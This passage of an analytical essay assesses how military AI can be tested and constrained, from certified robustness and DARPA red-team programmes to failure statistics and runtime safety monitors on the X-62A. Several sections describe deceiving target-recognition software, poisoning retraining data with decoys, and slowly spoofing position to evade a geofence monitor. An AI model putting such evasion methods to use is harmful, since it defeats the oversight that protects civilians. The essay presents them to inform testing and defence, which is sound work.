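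These results are strong evidence that high average skill does not imply robustness, but they don't give a failure rate for weapons. The researchers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of the program, whereas an enemy would have to capture, steal or imitate a weapon's software, or learn from real strikes. In other ways, a Go program should be easier to defend than a weapon's software. It is far stronger than any human, it trained entirely by playing against an opponent, and its attacker can only make legal moves, while an army hiding its vehicles has many more options.

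### A defence that comes with a proof

Training software against known attacks does not guarantee that it will resist unknown ones. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the software's answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved such a guarantee for a method that works with any classifier. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

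Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the share of noisy copies that the classifier puts in the most common class, and p_B the share in the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change smaller than the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 99 per cent becomes 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel, where pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white.

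The proof works because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes must stay the same. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes. With two classes, the winning class in that worst case keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) after a change of size d, where Φ turns standard deviations back into a share. If σ is 0.5 and the vote is 99 per cent to 1, the winner keeps at least 63 per cent after a change of size 1. The vote cannot tie until the change reaches a size of about 1.16, which is R.

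The software has to estimate the shares from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with very high probability. It also covers only whether the answer will stay the same, not whether it is correct. If the software already labels a tractor as a tank, the certificate applies to that wrong label.

On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the best version for a radius of 1.0 was right on 57 per cent of unaltered images, and both right and certified to that radius on 37 per cent. More recent classifiers probably do better, but a radius of 1.0 still allows only a small change, such as one pixel going from black to white or 1,000 pixels each changing by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

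A camouflage net changes far more than that. Suppose a vehicle fills 2,400 pixels of a black-and-white image and a net changes each by 60 levels. The size of the change is √2,400 × 60/255, or about 11.5. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the largest radius the method can achieve at about four times the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying against this net would therefore need noise with a standard deviation nearly three times the full range from black to white. That would leave very little of the vehicle visible, and accuracy falls as the noise increases. Cohen and colleagues note that a sharper camera would let the software tolerate more noise, but the net would then cover more pixels too.

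Pixel distance is a poor measure here because replacing the tank with a lorry of the same size might also change the image by about 11.5. A classifier with a certificate that large would have to give the same answer for both vehicles, which would defeat the classifier's purpose. The guarantee is useful against faint digital noise that someone adds to a data feed, but it doesn't cover a net, a decoy or a coat of mud.

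### What DARPA has published

DARPA (2019) introduced its programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) with the example of an altered stop sign that a driverless car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. The programme's public results are mostly tools. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed where researchers can test their defences against known attacks in varied scenarios. Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for evaluating and defending models. ExecutiveGov (2021) also reports a public dataset of real-world examples of adversarial patches like Turek's sticker.

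As GARD wound down in 2024, DARPA passed some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Turek called the defences state of the art but gave no figures on how well they worked. Budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop describe earlier defences as "brittle" because their designers had focused on individual attack methods and tested the defences weakly. Armory makes testing more consistent, but the Go results suggest that a good score against known attacks is poor evidence that a system will withstand a new one.

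DARPA's later programme, SABER, tests whole systems instead of models alone. DARPA's summary, *SABER*, says that researchers have usually demonstrated attacks on AI under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the risks to AI systems in the field remain "largely unknown". The lack of demonstrations could mean that such attacks are too fragile to work in mud, at a distance or in bad light, or that armies have had little reason to try them while jammers and nets work well enough.

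SABER's plan is to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it combine physical, electronic, cyber and AI-specific attacks. A self-driving ground vehicle comes first, then a drone. For the vehicle, the main measure is average speed with and without interference. For the drone, it is how often the mission succeeds or fails. Bastian's slides score the red team as follows:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

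This R is unrelated to the certified radius. P is performance under attack divided by performance without it, T and C are the normalised time and cost of producing the attack, and the weights θ add up to 1. A vehicle that an attack slows from 20 km/h to 8 km/h has a P of 0.4. Including time and cost is sensible because an attack that takes a year to prepare is much less of a threat than one that takes an hour. But R can rise because the red team works faster, even if the vehicle is no easier to stop, so using R to compare two vehicles requires holding the red team's skill constant.

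The results do not appear to be public yet. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had received a two-year, $4 million SABER contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

### Jamming and decoys in Ukraine

Jamming, unlike adversarial stickers, is routine in the war in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes constant jamming, counter-jamming and broken connections. Euromaidan Press's timeline of the drone war dates electronic warfare against drones to 2023. Russia introduced drones controlled through fibre-optic cable in 2024 to get around it, and by 2025 both sides were racing to build autonomous drones.

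The link to a small attack drone is often weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, software on some Ukrainian drones takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told the outlet that the current stage is "task-level autonomy", which includes automatic tracking and guidance onto the target.

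Militaries have a strong incentive to adopt autonomous navigation. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimates that it raises the rate of successful engagements from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent (*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Center for Strategic and International Studies). Some of that gain comes from relying less on the pilot's skill rather than from resisting jamming. The figure also does not show how often drones follow the wrong vehicle, which they can do even when they resist jamming.

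Autonomy in the last stage of a drone's flight protects it against jamming but leaves it more exposed to other kinds of attack. Without a pilot's corrections, the strike depends on the software tracking the right object through smoke, nets and decoys. There may also be nobody able to call off the attack. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 1,000 metres in 36 seconds and the last 100 in under 4. A pilot could do little in 4 seconds even with a perfect link, but 36 seconds may be long enough to notice a civilian car pulling up beside the target. A fibre-optic cable also protects against jamming and keeps the pilot in control, but the drone has to trail it all the way to the target.

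CSIS also reports that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but that the models need constant updates from real battlefield data as the enemy gets better at evading them. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine retrained publicly available models on its own frontline recordings. Frequent retraining shortens how long a new form of camouflage works, but it also gives the enemy a way to influence the training data. If a decoy fools the person labelling the images, the next model could be trained on it as an example of a real tank. Bastian's map includes this vulnerability, although no public account shows that anyone has exploited it in Ukraine.

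### Deceiving crews and deceiving software

Software can reportedly recognize some decoys as fake, which is a fair objection to treating deception as mainly a problem for machines. Armies built decoys to fool human crews long before they had image-recognition software, and crews also get tired and frightened. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Veerabadran and others whose title states that subtle image manipulations influence both human and machine perception.

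The familiar examples do not show whether people or software are easier to fool. DARPA notes that a person would have no difficulty reading the altered stop sign, but the sign was altered to test software. Decoys in Ukraine may fool people more easily than software because they were built to fool people. If so, software's advantage could shrink as the builders learn what it responds to.

A fair comparison would give crews, software, and crews using software the same scenes, sensors and time limits. A separate deception team would work against each of the three, with the same budget as the other teams, and adapt over several rounds. In response, crews would receive briefings and developers would retrain the software. After each round, the testers would count missed targets and strikes on civilian objects, and record how much time and money each deception team needed.

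Repeated rounds of attack and defense matter because people and software may recover at different speeds. In Go, people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack, but the Go program KataGo kept losing to variants of it even after extensive retraining. Software does have the advantage that an army can send a working fix to every drone at once. Until then, every drone running the same version has the same weakness, so an enemy who finds a pattern that fools one can paint it on every vehicle.

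## What testing before deployment can show

An army that ran trials before deployment might record no failures. It could use statistics to calculate exactly how much that result proves, which for rare failures is much less than most people would expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence rule out every value of p that would produce a clean series less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies:

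(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It slightly overestimates the limit for short series. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, gives exact limits of 13.9 per cent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 per cent after 50.

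Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000. Even distinguishing a system that succeeds 60 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time takes about 356 trials of each, according to the same survey.

Engineers met this limit long before neural networks became common. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA in 1993, considers aircraft software that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing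 Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

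### How war breaks the assumptions

These sums assume that trials are independent, that they represent the conditions of use, and that the system stays the same.

Suppose an army runs its 30,000 trials as 100 flights a day for 300 days. Flights on the same day share the weather, the crews and the arrangement of targets. If all the flights on a given day succeeded or failed together, the army would have only 300 independent results and could claim only that the failure rate was below 1 per cent. Its evidence is worth somewhere between 300 and 30,000 independent trials, depending on how strongly the outcomes of same-day flights are linked. Failures are also linked after deployment, because drones running the same software share its weaknesses.

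Unrepresentative trials can be a bigger problem. Suppose trials find a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in clear air, but 2 per cent of real attacks take place in smoke, where the software fails one time in 20. The overall failure rate is then about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from conditions that the trials left out. An enemy who discovers the weakness will make more smoke, and if half of all attacks then take place in smoke, the rate rises to about 250 in 10,000.

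The system also changes over time as lenses wear, new crews arrive, and developers retrain the software. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing failure rate requires even more testing, because testers must estimate it separately for each period that matters.

Car makers have looked hard for ways to reduce road testing. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed these methods and found that every one had missing steps or other serious shortcomings. None could fully replace driving on real roads. Testing military AI is harder still, because an enemy can deliberately change the conditions in which it operates.

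### A million combinations of conditions

Testers can't make trials representative by covering every combination of conditions, because there are too many. If 20 conditions, such as snow, dusk, smoke, nets and jamming, can each be present or absent, they form 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. At ten minutes per trial, a team working without a break would need about 20 years to try each combination once. Even then, one successful trial would show little about how reliably the system works in that combination, since a system that fails 95 per cent of the time would still pass about one trial in 20.

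Designed experiments reduce the number of trials by changing many factors at once, so that each trial provides information about all of them. A covering array, one such design, is a list of trials that includes every combination of settings for any two, three or more factors at least once. There are 120 ways to choose three of 10 yes-or-no factors, and each group of three has eight combinations of settings, which makes 960 to cover. A single trial covers 120 of them. The array printed in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* covers all 960 in 13 trials, while testing every combination of all 10 factors would take 1,024.

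Testing combinations of a few factors works if failures depend on only a few factors at a time, as they usually do in ordinary software. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported that nobody had yet seen a fault that required seven factors to coincide, and that three-way testing found about 90 per cent of the bugs in the studies they drew on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Kuhn and Kacker worked, calls this pattern the interaction rule and, on that basis, describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", within reason.

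The rule applies only partly to recognition software. In an ordinary program, according to slides from NIST (2016), a combination of factors changes which code the program runs. If the code for jamming at night contains a mistake, one jammed night flight has a good chance of exposing it. A neural network has no separate code for jammed nights. Its answer depends on the details of each image, so it may find the tank on one such night and miss it on the next. Testers therefore have to repeat each trial. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent in each of the 13 settings, they would need about 3,900 trials without a failure, compared with about 307,000 for all 1,024. The larger problem is that an array covers only the factors that testers have listed, and an enemy will look for others.

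### What simulation adds

Simulated trials are cheap enough to run by the million. A million simulated flights without a failure would show that the weapon fails fewer than 3 times in a million in the simulator. To learn what that means for real flights, testers have to fly some of the same scenarios for real and compare the results. If they fly 200 without a failure, those flights alone support only the claim that the real failure rate is below 1.5 per cent. Any stronger claim depends on the testers' confidence that the simulator reproduces whatever makes the real weapon fail.

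Artificial data can look realistic to a person and still be a poor test of an AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), tells developers to validate such data by how the AI operates on it, because AI may respond to different features than a person does. A simulated road might look perfect to an engineer but have the wrong gravel texture, and the radar network that recognised vehicles partly by the ground around them could depend on that texture. The ministry also requires teams to analyse and mitigate any differences between the test environment and the operational one.

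Armed forces have published very little that would let outsiders measure the gap between their simulators and the field. Research on recorded images gives some idea of how large a gap between test and use can be. The Dutch infrared detector described earlier lost more than half its score on images from a drone flying low over a new place. A simulator that did not reproduce that change of view and place would not have shown any of the drop. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

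Simulation is more reliable when testers use it to find failures. If a weapon fails in a simulated flight and then fails the same way in a real one, the engineers have learned about a real failure, even if the simulator is crude.

Bayesian methods formally combine trial results with other knowledge. Testers start with a belief about the failure rate, update it with each result, and approve the system once they are confident enough that the rate meets the requirement. If they start with no opinion, they still need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent sure of a rate below 1 in 10,000. If their initial belief is worth 20,000 failure-free trials, they need only 10,000 more, but two-thirds of the case for approval then rests on their judgement. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) applies this approach to software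 that learned to land an aircraft in a simplified simulation. Linked disturbances and changing environments are common on a battlefield, and the paper acknowledges that both could complicate the estimate.

### Starting again after each update

Retraining can change every number in a neural network, so the retrained network is strictly a new system that has not yet completed any trials without failure. An army that updated its software every week would need about 4,300 failure-free trials a day to show that each version fails less than once in 10,000 trials. Ukraine's developers, who retrain models on recent frontline recordings, have good reason not to wait for that much testing.

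For conventional programs, engineers have tried to predict the reliability of new versions with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from failures already fixed in earlier versions. Butler and Finelli tested this approach on data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent per input after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years. That calculation optimistically assumes that every fix improves the program. Retraining a network to recognise tanks under nets, for example, may make it worse at recognising tractors. Engineers call the severe form of this problem catastrophic forgetting.

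Regression testing means running old tests again on a new version to check that it still does what the previous one did. The UK Ministry of Defence requires it after updates, along with new tests for the behaviour that the update should have added. Regression testing is good at detecting when an update has removed an ability. If the new version misses tractors that the old one handled, testing it on the stored images of tractors will reveal the failure. But passing the old tests does not restore all the evidence they provided for the previous version, because developers who see the results of the same tests week after week tend to adjust the software until it passes. The stored images then gradually start to act as training data.

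Fresh, unlabelled images can restore more. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same images and count how often they disagree. The new version's error rate cannot exceed the old version's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, because wherever the two agree they are either both right or both wrong. If they disagree on 50 of 100,000 images, the update has raised the error rate by roughly 5 in 10,000 at most, and a person can inspect all 50. This saves much work when an update is small. An update large enough to matter against a new kind of camouflage will make the versions disagree often, which makes the old evidence less useful. The comparison covers only conditions like those in the images.

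### Criteria for readiness

The US military and NASA rate new equipment on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in operation). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the scale misses the ways AI fails. A model could reach level 7, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

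They propose five further gates. Alignment is the degree to which the system keeps to its commanders' goals and rules of engagement, and justified confidence is test evidence that it works within an acceptable margin of risk. Governance includes version control and a way to shut the system down. Data readiness means that the training and test data suit the mission, and human readiness means that the operators know the system's limits. A drone trained only on summer images would score poorly on data readiness for a winter operation, even if it had passed every test so far.

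The scheme doesn't make the statistics any easier. Its gates have no numerical thresholds, and Browne and Bailey accept that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible in an open environment. It does change the form of the decision. They would let an army field a system that only partly meets a criterion if the need were urgent, provided that the army recorded the shortfall and took steps to limit it. They would also treat some low scores, for instance on alignment or confidence, as grounds to stop. A commander who reads "no winter data" on a form can at least avoid using the drone in snow. But urgent need is normal in war, so without fixed thresholds armies could easily come to use the exception routinely.

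### Who bears the risk, and who calls it tolerable

Browne and Bailey leave open how much risk is acceptable. Taddeo and colleagues suggest building on a principle from British safety law, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace regulator, notes that the courts have said little about this principle beyond the key case, Edwards v National Coal Board, which concerned whether mine owners had to secure an underground road. According to HSE, the Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. In practice, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

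HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces three bands of risk to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, those in the middle band are tolerable only if the people running the activity have made them as low as reasonably practicable, and those in the bottom band are broadly acceptable.

In the invented search for 20 enemy armoured vehicles among 2,000, suppose the software performs as it did in trials and the weapon strikes the first vehicle the software flags. The weapon then has a 51 per cent chance of hitting one of the 1,980 other vehicles, so each of their drivers faces a risk of about 1 in 3,900 per flight. For comparison, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recount that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people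 a year. If a strike kills the driver, the risk from a single flight is more than twice that yearly ceiling. Nobody expects war to meet peacetime limits, but the comparison shows how far the top band would have to move before such a flight could count as tolerable.

The average also obscures the risk to the people in most danger. HSE (2025) advises assessors to consider hypothetical people at greatest risk. Here, those would be the drivers of bulldozers and other machines that resemble tanks.

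A commander could shrink the search area, close the roads or have an operator approve each strike, and ALARP would require each of these unless its burden was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ALARP is harder to apply when a precaution moves risk from one group to another. Sending a patrol to identify the vehicles would protect the drivers but endanger the patrol, and using the weapon instead does the reverse. HSE counts any risk that a measure adds for other people against its benefits. An army following this rule could not count the safety of soldiers who stay at home without also counting the danger to drivers, but the rule does not settle how much danger a soldier should accept to protect a driver.

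ALARP grew out of an employer's duty to look after its workers, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* extends it to all defence activities on that basis. Unlike a factory's neighbours, the drivers in the square can't complain to a regulator or vote for a stricter one. The attacking state estimates the risk, receives the benefit and decides whether the risk is tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West hold that technologists should quantify risks and democratic institutions should set the limits. That would be better than letting the weapon's manufacturer set them, but foreign civilians don't vote in the attacking state's elections. IHL is what protects them, and an attack may still be disproportionate after the commander has reduced the risk as far as practicable. Taddeo and colleagues themselves say that an ALARP framework would not be enough on its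 own.

Another way to set the limit is to compare the AI with whatever it replaces. The UK Ministry of Defence lets developers argue that the AI poses no greater risk than the existing technology or human decision-makers. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The comparison is useful, since a commander choosing between this weapon and an artillery barrage needs to know which would kill fewer civilians. But equal averages can hide unequal risks. If pilots and software both misidentify 1 per cent of vehicles, the pilots' mistakes will be scattered, while the software may make the same mistake about every yellow bulldozer in the district.

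### Testing a bounded use

Armies have always fielded weapons that sometimes fail, such as shells with a known dud rate, so it would be odd to demand near-certainty only from software. The million-year figures also apply to failures far rarer than those most weapons testers need to rule out. Showing that a drone's navigation fails less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, which ten drones flying ten hours a day would complete in a month. Kalra and Paddock found that driverless cars could demonstrate acceptable crash and injury rates, though not death rates, in a few million miles. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), a paper from Britain's defence research laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

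An army therefore needs to be able to test a particular, limited use well enough. The UK Ministry of Defence requires constraints on an AI system's behaviour, whether in space, time or function, partly because they make its risks easier to quantify. In the vehicle search, suppose the commander wants at most a 1 per cent chance of any false detection while the software examines every vehicle in the search area. If constraints reduce the number of civilian vehicles in that area, the software doesn't have to be as reliable on each one, and the testers need fewer trials.

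| Search area | Other vehicles present | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate per vehicle | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 square kilometres | 1,980 | 1 in 197,000 | about 590,000 |
| 4 square kilometres | 79 | 1 in 7,900 | about 24,000 |
| 4 square kilometres, roads closed | 5 | 1 in 500 | about 1,500 |

An army could run 1,500 trials with different vehicles in the right season and terrain, but not 590,000 independent ones. A small area is also easier to represent in tests, because testers can photograph its roads and buildings beforehand. Some uses cannot be limited in these ways. Under the ministry's policy, the risk of such uses will sometimes be too great, and AI then "must not be adopted".

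This is a good answer to general pessimism about testing, especially where the surroundings are simple, as when a ship defends itself against missiles over open sea. It is weaker on land because the limits can fail. If people ignore the road closure and 50 civilian vehicles are in the area instead of 5, the chance of a false detection rises from 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent, with no change in the software. Spoofed satellite signals could also move the search to roads that the testers never photographed.

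## Limits enforced while the system runs

Limits on where and when a weapon may operate make its risks small enough to test, but only if the limits hold during the attack. Engineers can enforce them with a second, much simpler component that can override the software that finds and pursues targets. That software is a poor choice for enforcing the limits because nobody can test it fully.

### A simple component that overrules a complex one

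In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then calculated that the jet was about to crash, rolled its wings level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance, which works the same way when a neural network is flying the aircraft.

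The learned controller, which engineers do not trust, proposes an action many times a second. A simpler component, the runtime monitor, predicts where each action would lead and checks whether the system could still recover safely from there. If it could, the action goes through unchanged; otherwise, a simple backup controller takes over. The backup might brake a ground vehicle to a halt or put a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, into a holding circle.

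The monitor has to check whether the system can still recover, because a system can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time.

The monitor does not depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers can verify the monitor and the backup once, and the results still hold when developers retrain the controller. For example, a proof that a drone will stay inside a boundary still applies even if developers update the controller every week. The proof covers only what the monitor checks, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not replace confidence in the main controller.

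*Physical AI* lists four things the monitor needs in order to work, none of which an alarm alone provides: authority to intervene, up-to-date estimates of the system's state, enough speed to meet each control deadline, and a workable alternative to the action it blocks.

### When to brake

Suppose an uncrewed vehicle is driving at 20 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area. Its brakes slow it by 4 m/s every second, and they take effect half a second after the monitor's command. The vehicle covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and another 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m while braking. The monitor must therefore trigger the brakes at least 60 m before the boundary. If jamming adds up to 40 m of error to the measured position, the vehicle may be 40 m closer to the boundary than it appears, so the monitor must trigger the brakes at a measured distance of at least 100 m.

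For speed v, delay τ, braking rate b and position error e, the distance is:

D = vτ + v² / (2b) + e

| Conditions | Delay | Braking | Position error | Distance at which to order the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, dry road | 10 m | 50 m | 0 m | 60 m |
| 20 m/s, dry road, jamming | 10 m | 50 m | 40 m | 100 m |
| 20 m/s, ice halves the braking rate | 10 m | 100 m | 0 m | 110 m |
| 30 m/s, dry road, jamming | 15 m | 112.5 m | 40 m | 167.5 m |

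These distances are only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate them. If the monitor assumes a dry road and the road is icy, it orders the stop at 60 m and the vehicle crosses the boundary at about 14 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues say that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system departs significantly from the model. Engineers can plan for the worst braking they expect, but the vehicle will then stop earlier on every dry road.

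Margins also use up space. In a square 2 km on each side, a 100 m margin along every edge leaves 3.24 of the 4 square kilometres. If spoofing can shift the measured position by 3 km, the margin has to be 3 km too, which leaves none of that square and only 16 of the 100 square kilometres in a square 10 km on each side.

Somebody also has to know how large the error can be, which is difficult. A simple check would catch a reported position that jumps 3 km in one second, because the vehicle cannot move that fast. It would probably miss an enemy who shifted the reported position by one metre a second, which adds up to 3 km in 50 minutes. Comparing the satellite position with other sensors, such as cameras that recognise landmarks, would help, as long as the enemy cannot mislead those too.

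### The barrier condition

Waiting for the last safe moment and then braking hard makes for an abrupt intervention. A control barrier function lets the monitor intervene gradually. Engineers choose a function h of the system's state x so that h(x) ≥ 0 in every safe state, and require the controller to keep

h' ≥ −a·h

where h' is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. Even if h falls as fast as the condition allows, it shrinks in proportion to e^(−at), which never reaches zero, so a system that starts in a safe state stays in one.

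In the simplest version, h is the distance to the boundary. A vehicle heading straight for the boundary at speed v has h' = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ a·h, a speed limit that falls as the vehicle approaches. If a is 0.2 per second, the limit is 20 m/s at 100 m, 10 m/s at 50 m and 2 m/s at 10 m. Following that limit down from 20 m/s requires braking of 0.2 × 20 = 4 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver, assuming no delay. Following it down from 30 m/s would require 6 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver, so the proof would no longer apply to the real vehicle.

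Engineers therefore have to build the machine's physical limits into h, for instance by using the distance that would remain after a full stop. It is very hard to find a suitable formula for a machine as complicated as a fighter jet. Engineers often instead simulate a backup manoeuvre from the current state, and count that state as safe if the simulation stays within the limits and ends somewhere known to be safe.

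*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) identifies a weakness in this approach: the filter evaluates the main controller's plan only by what the backup could do. If the backup can only brake, the filter may stop a vehicle in front of a gap it could easily have steered through. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, describe existing designs as overly conservative but still able, in principle, to allow violations.

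Too much caution is a safety problem because people switch off systems that get in their way. The designers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They wanted it to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to recover, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Commanders might well turn off a geofence (a boundary enforced by software) if it kept aborting valid attacks.

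### The X-62A flights

The best-documented military use of this idea is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that other software can fly it. AI agents trained for air combat first flew it in December 2022, across 12 flights. According to DARPA, the agents fought simulated adversaries with simulated weapons and behaved somewhat differently than they had in simulation.

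The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, enforced the limits. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, it disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands it to a safety pilot. The school left this system unchanged when it installed machine-learning software. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the new agents "completely unproven robots" but said that no test carried more risk than a normal F-16 flight.

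In September 2023, an AI agent flew the X-62A in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Changing so much code so quickly would have been reckless without a separate safety system that stayed the same.

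Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, DARPA also says the AI broke none of the training rules that protect pilots. There appears to be no public count of how often the automatic safety monitor intervened. The outcome of the dogfights is classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

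The team also changed what the agents learned. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added one before live flights. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies involved, says that pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot, and that engineers then trained it to limit its closing speed according to range. Such training makes a dangerous approach less likely, but only a separate monitor can block one the agent still attempts.

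*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test of barrier functions on the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot, not an AI, tried to force the jet through its limits in 14 test scenarios over five flights. The limits included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence, and a load of between 0.2 and 4 g. The software mixed the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and gave the backup more weight as the jet neared a limit. The jet never crossed the geofence or the altitude limits. It did exceed the load limits by fractions of a g, because it responded to commands in a more complicated way than the software's model predicted. That model treated the jet as a single point and ignored the wind.

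The test is good evidence that software can enforce limits on height and position, because a pilot deliberately trying to break a limit is a demanding substitute for a faulty neural network. In earlier work, Singletary and colleagues' method also stopped a small four-rotor drone flying at more than 100 km/h before it reached a geofence. That drone is closer to the kind armies use in large numbers.

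The X-62A programme has since moved on to harder tasks. Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion agent flew more than 100 test points, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents used live infrared data to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. The school also tested improved rules to keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

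All of this took place on a test range. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A had not flown in contested conditions or against uncooperative adversaries. DARPA (2026), announcing AI-controlled flights by a group of otherwise standard F-16s, acknowledged that many hard questions remain about how far people can trust AI in combat. The safety trips protected the aircraft and its crew. They did not have to determine whether a target was lawful, because the test team had already decided what the AI would fight.

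### Limits on time, area and number

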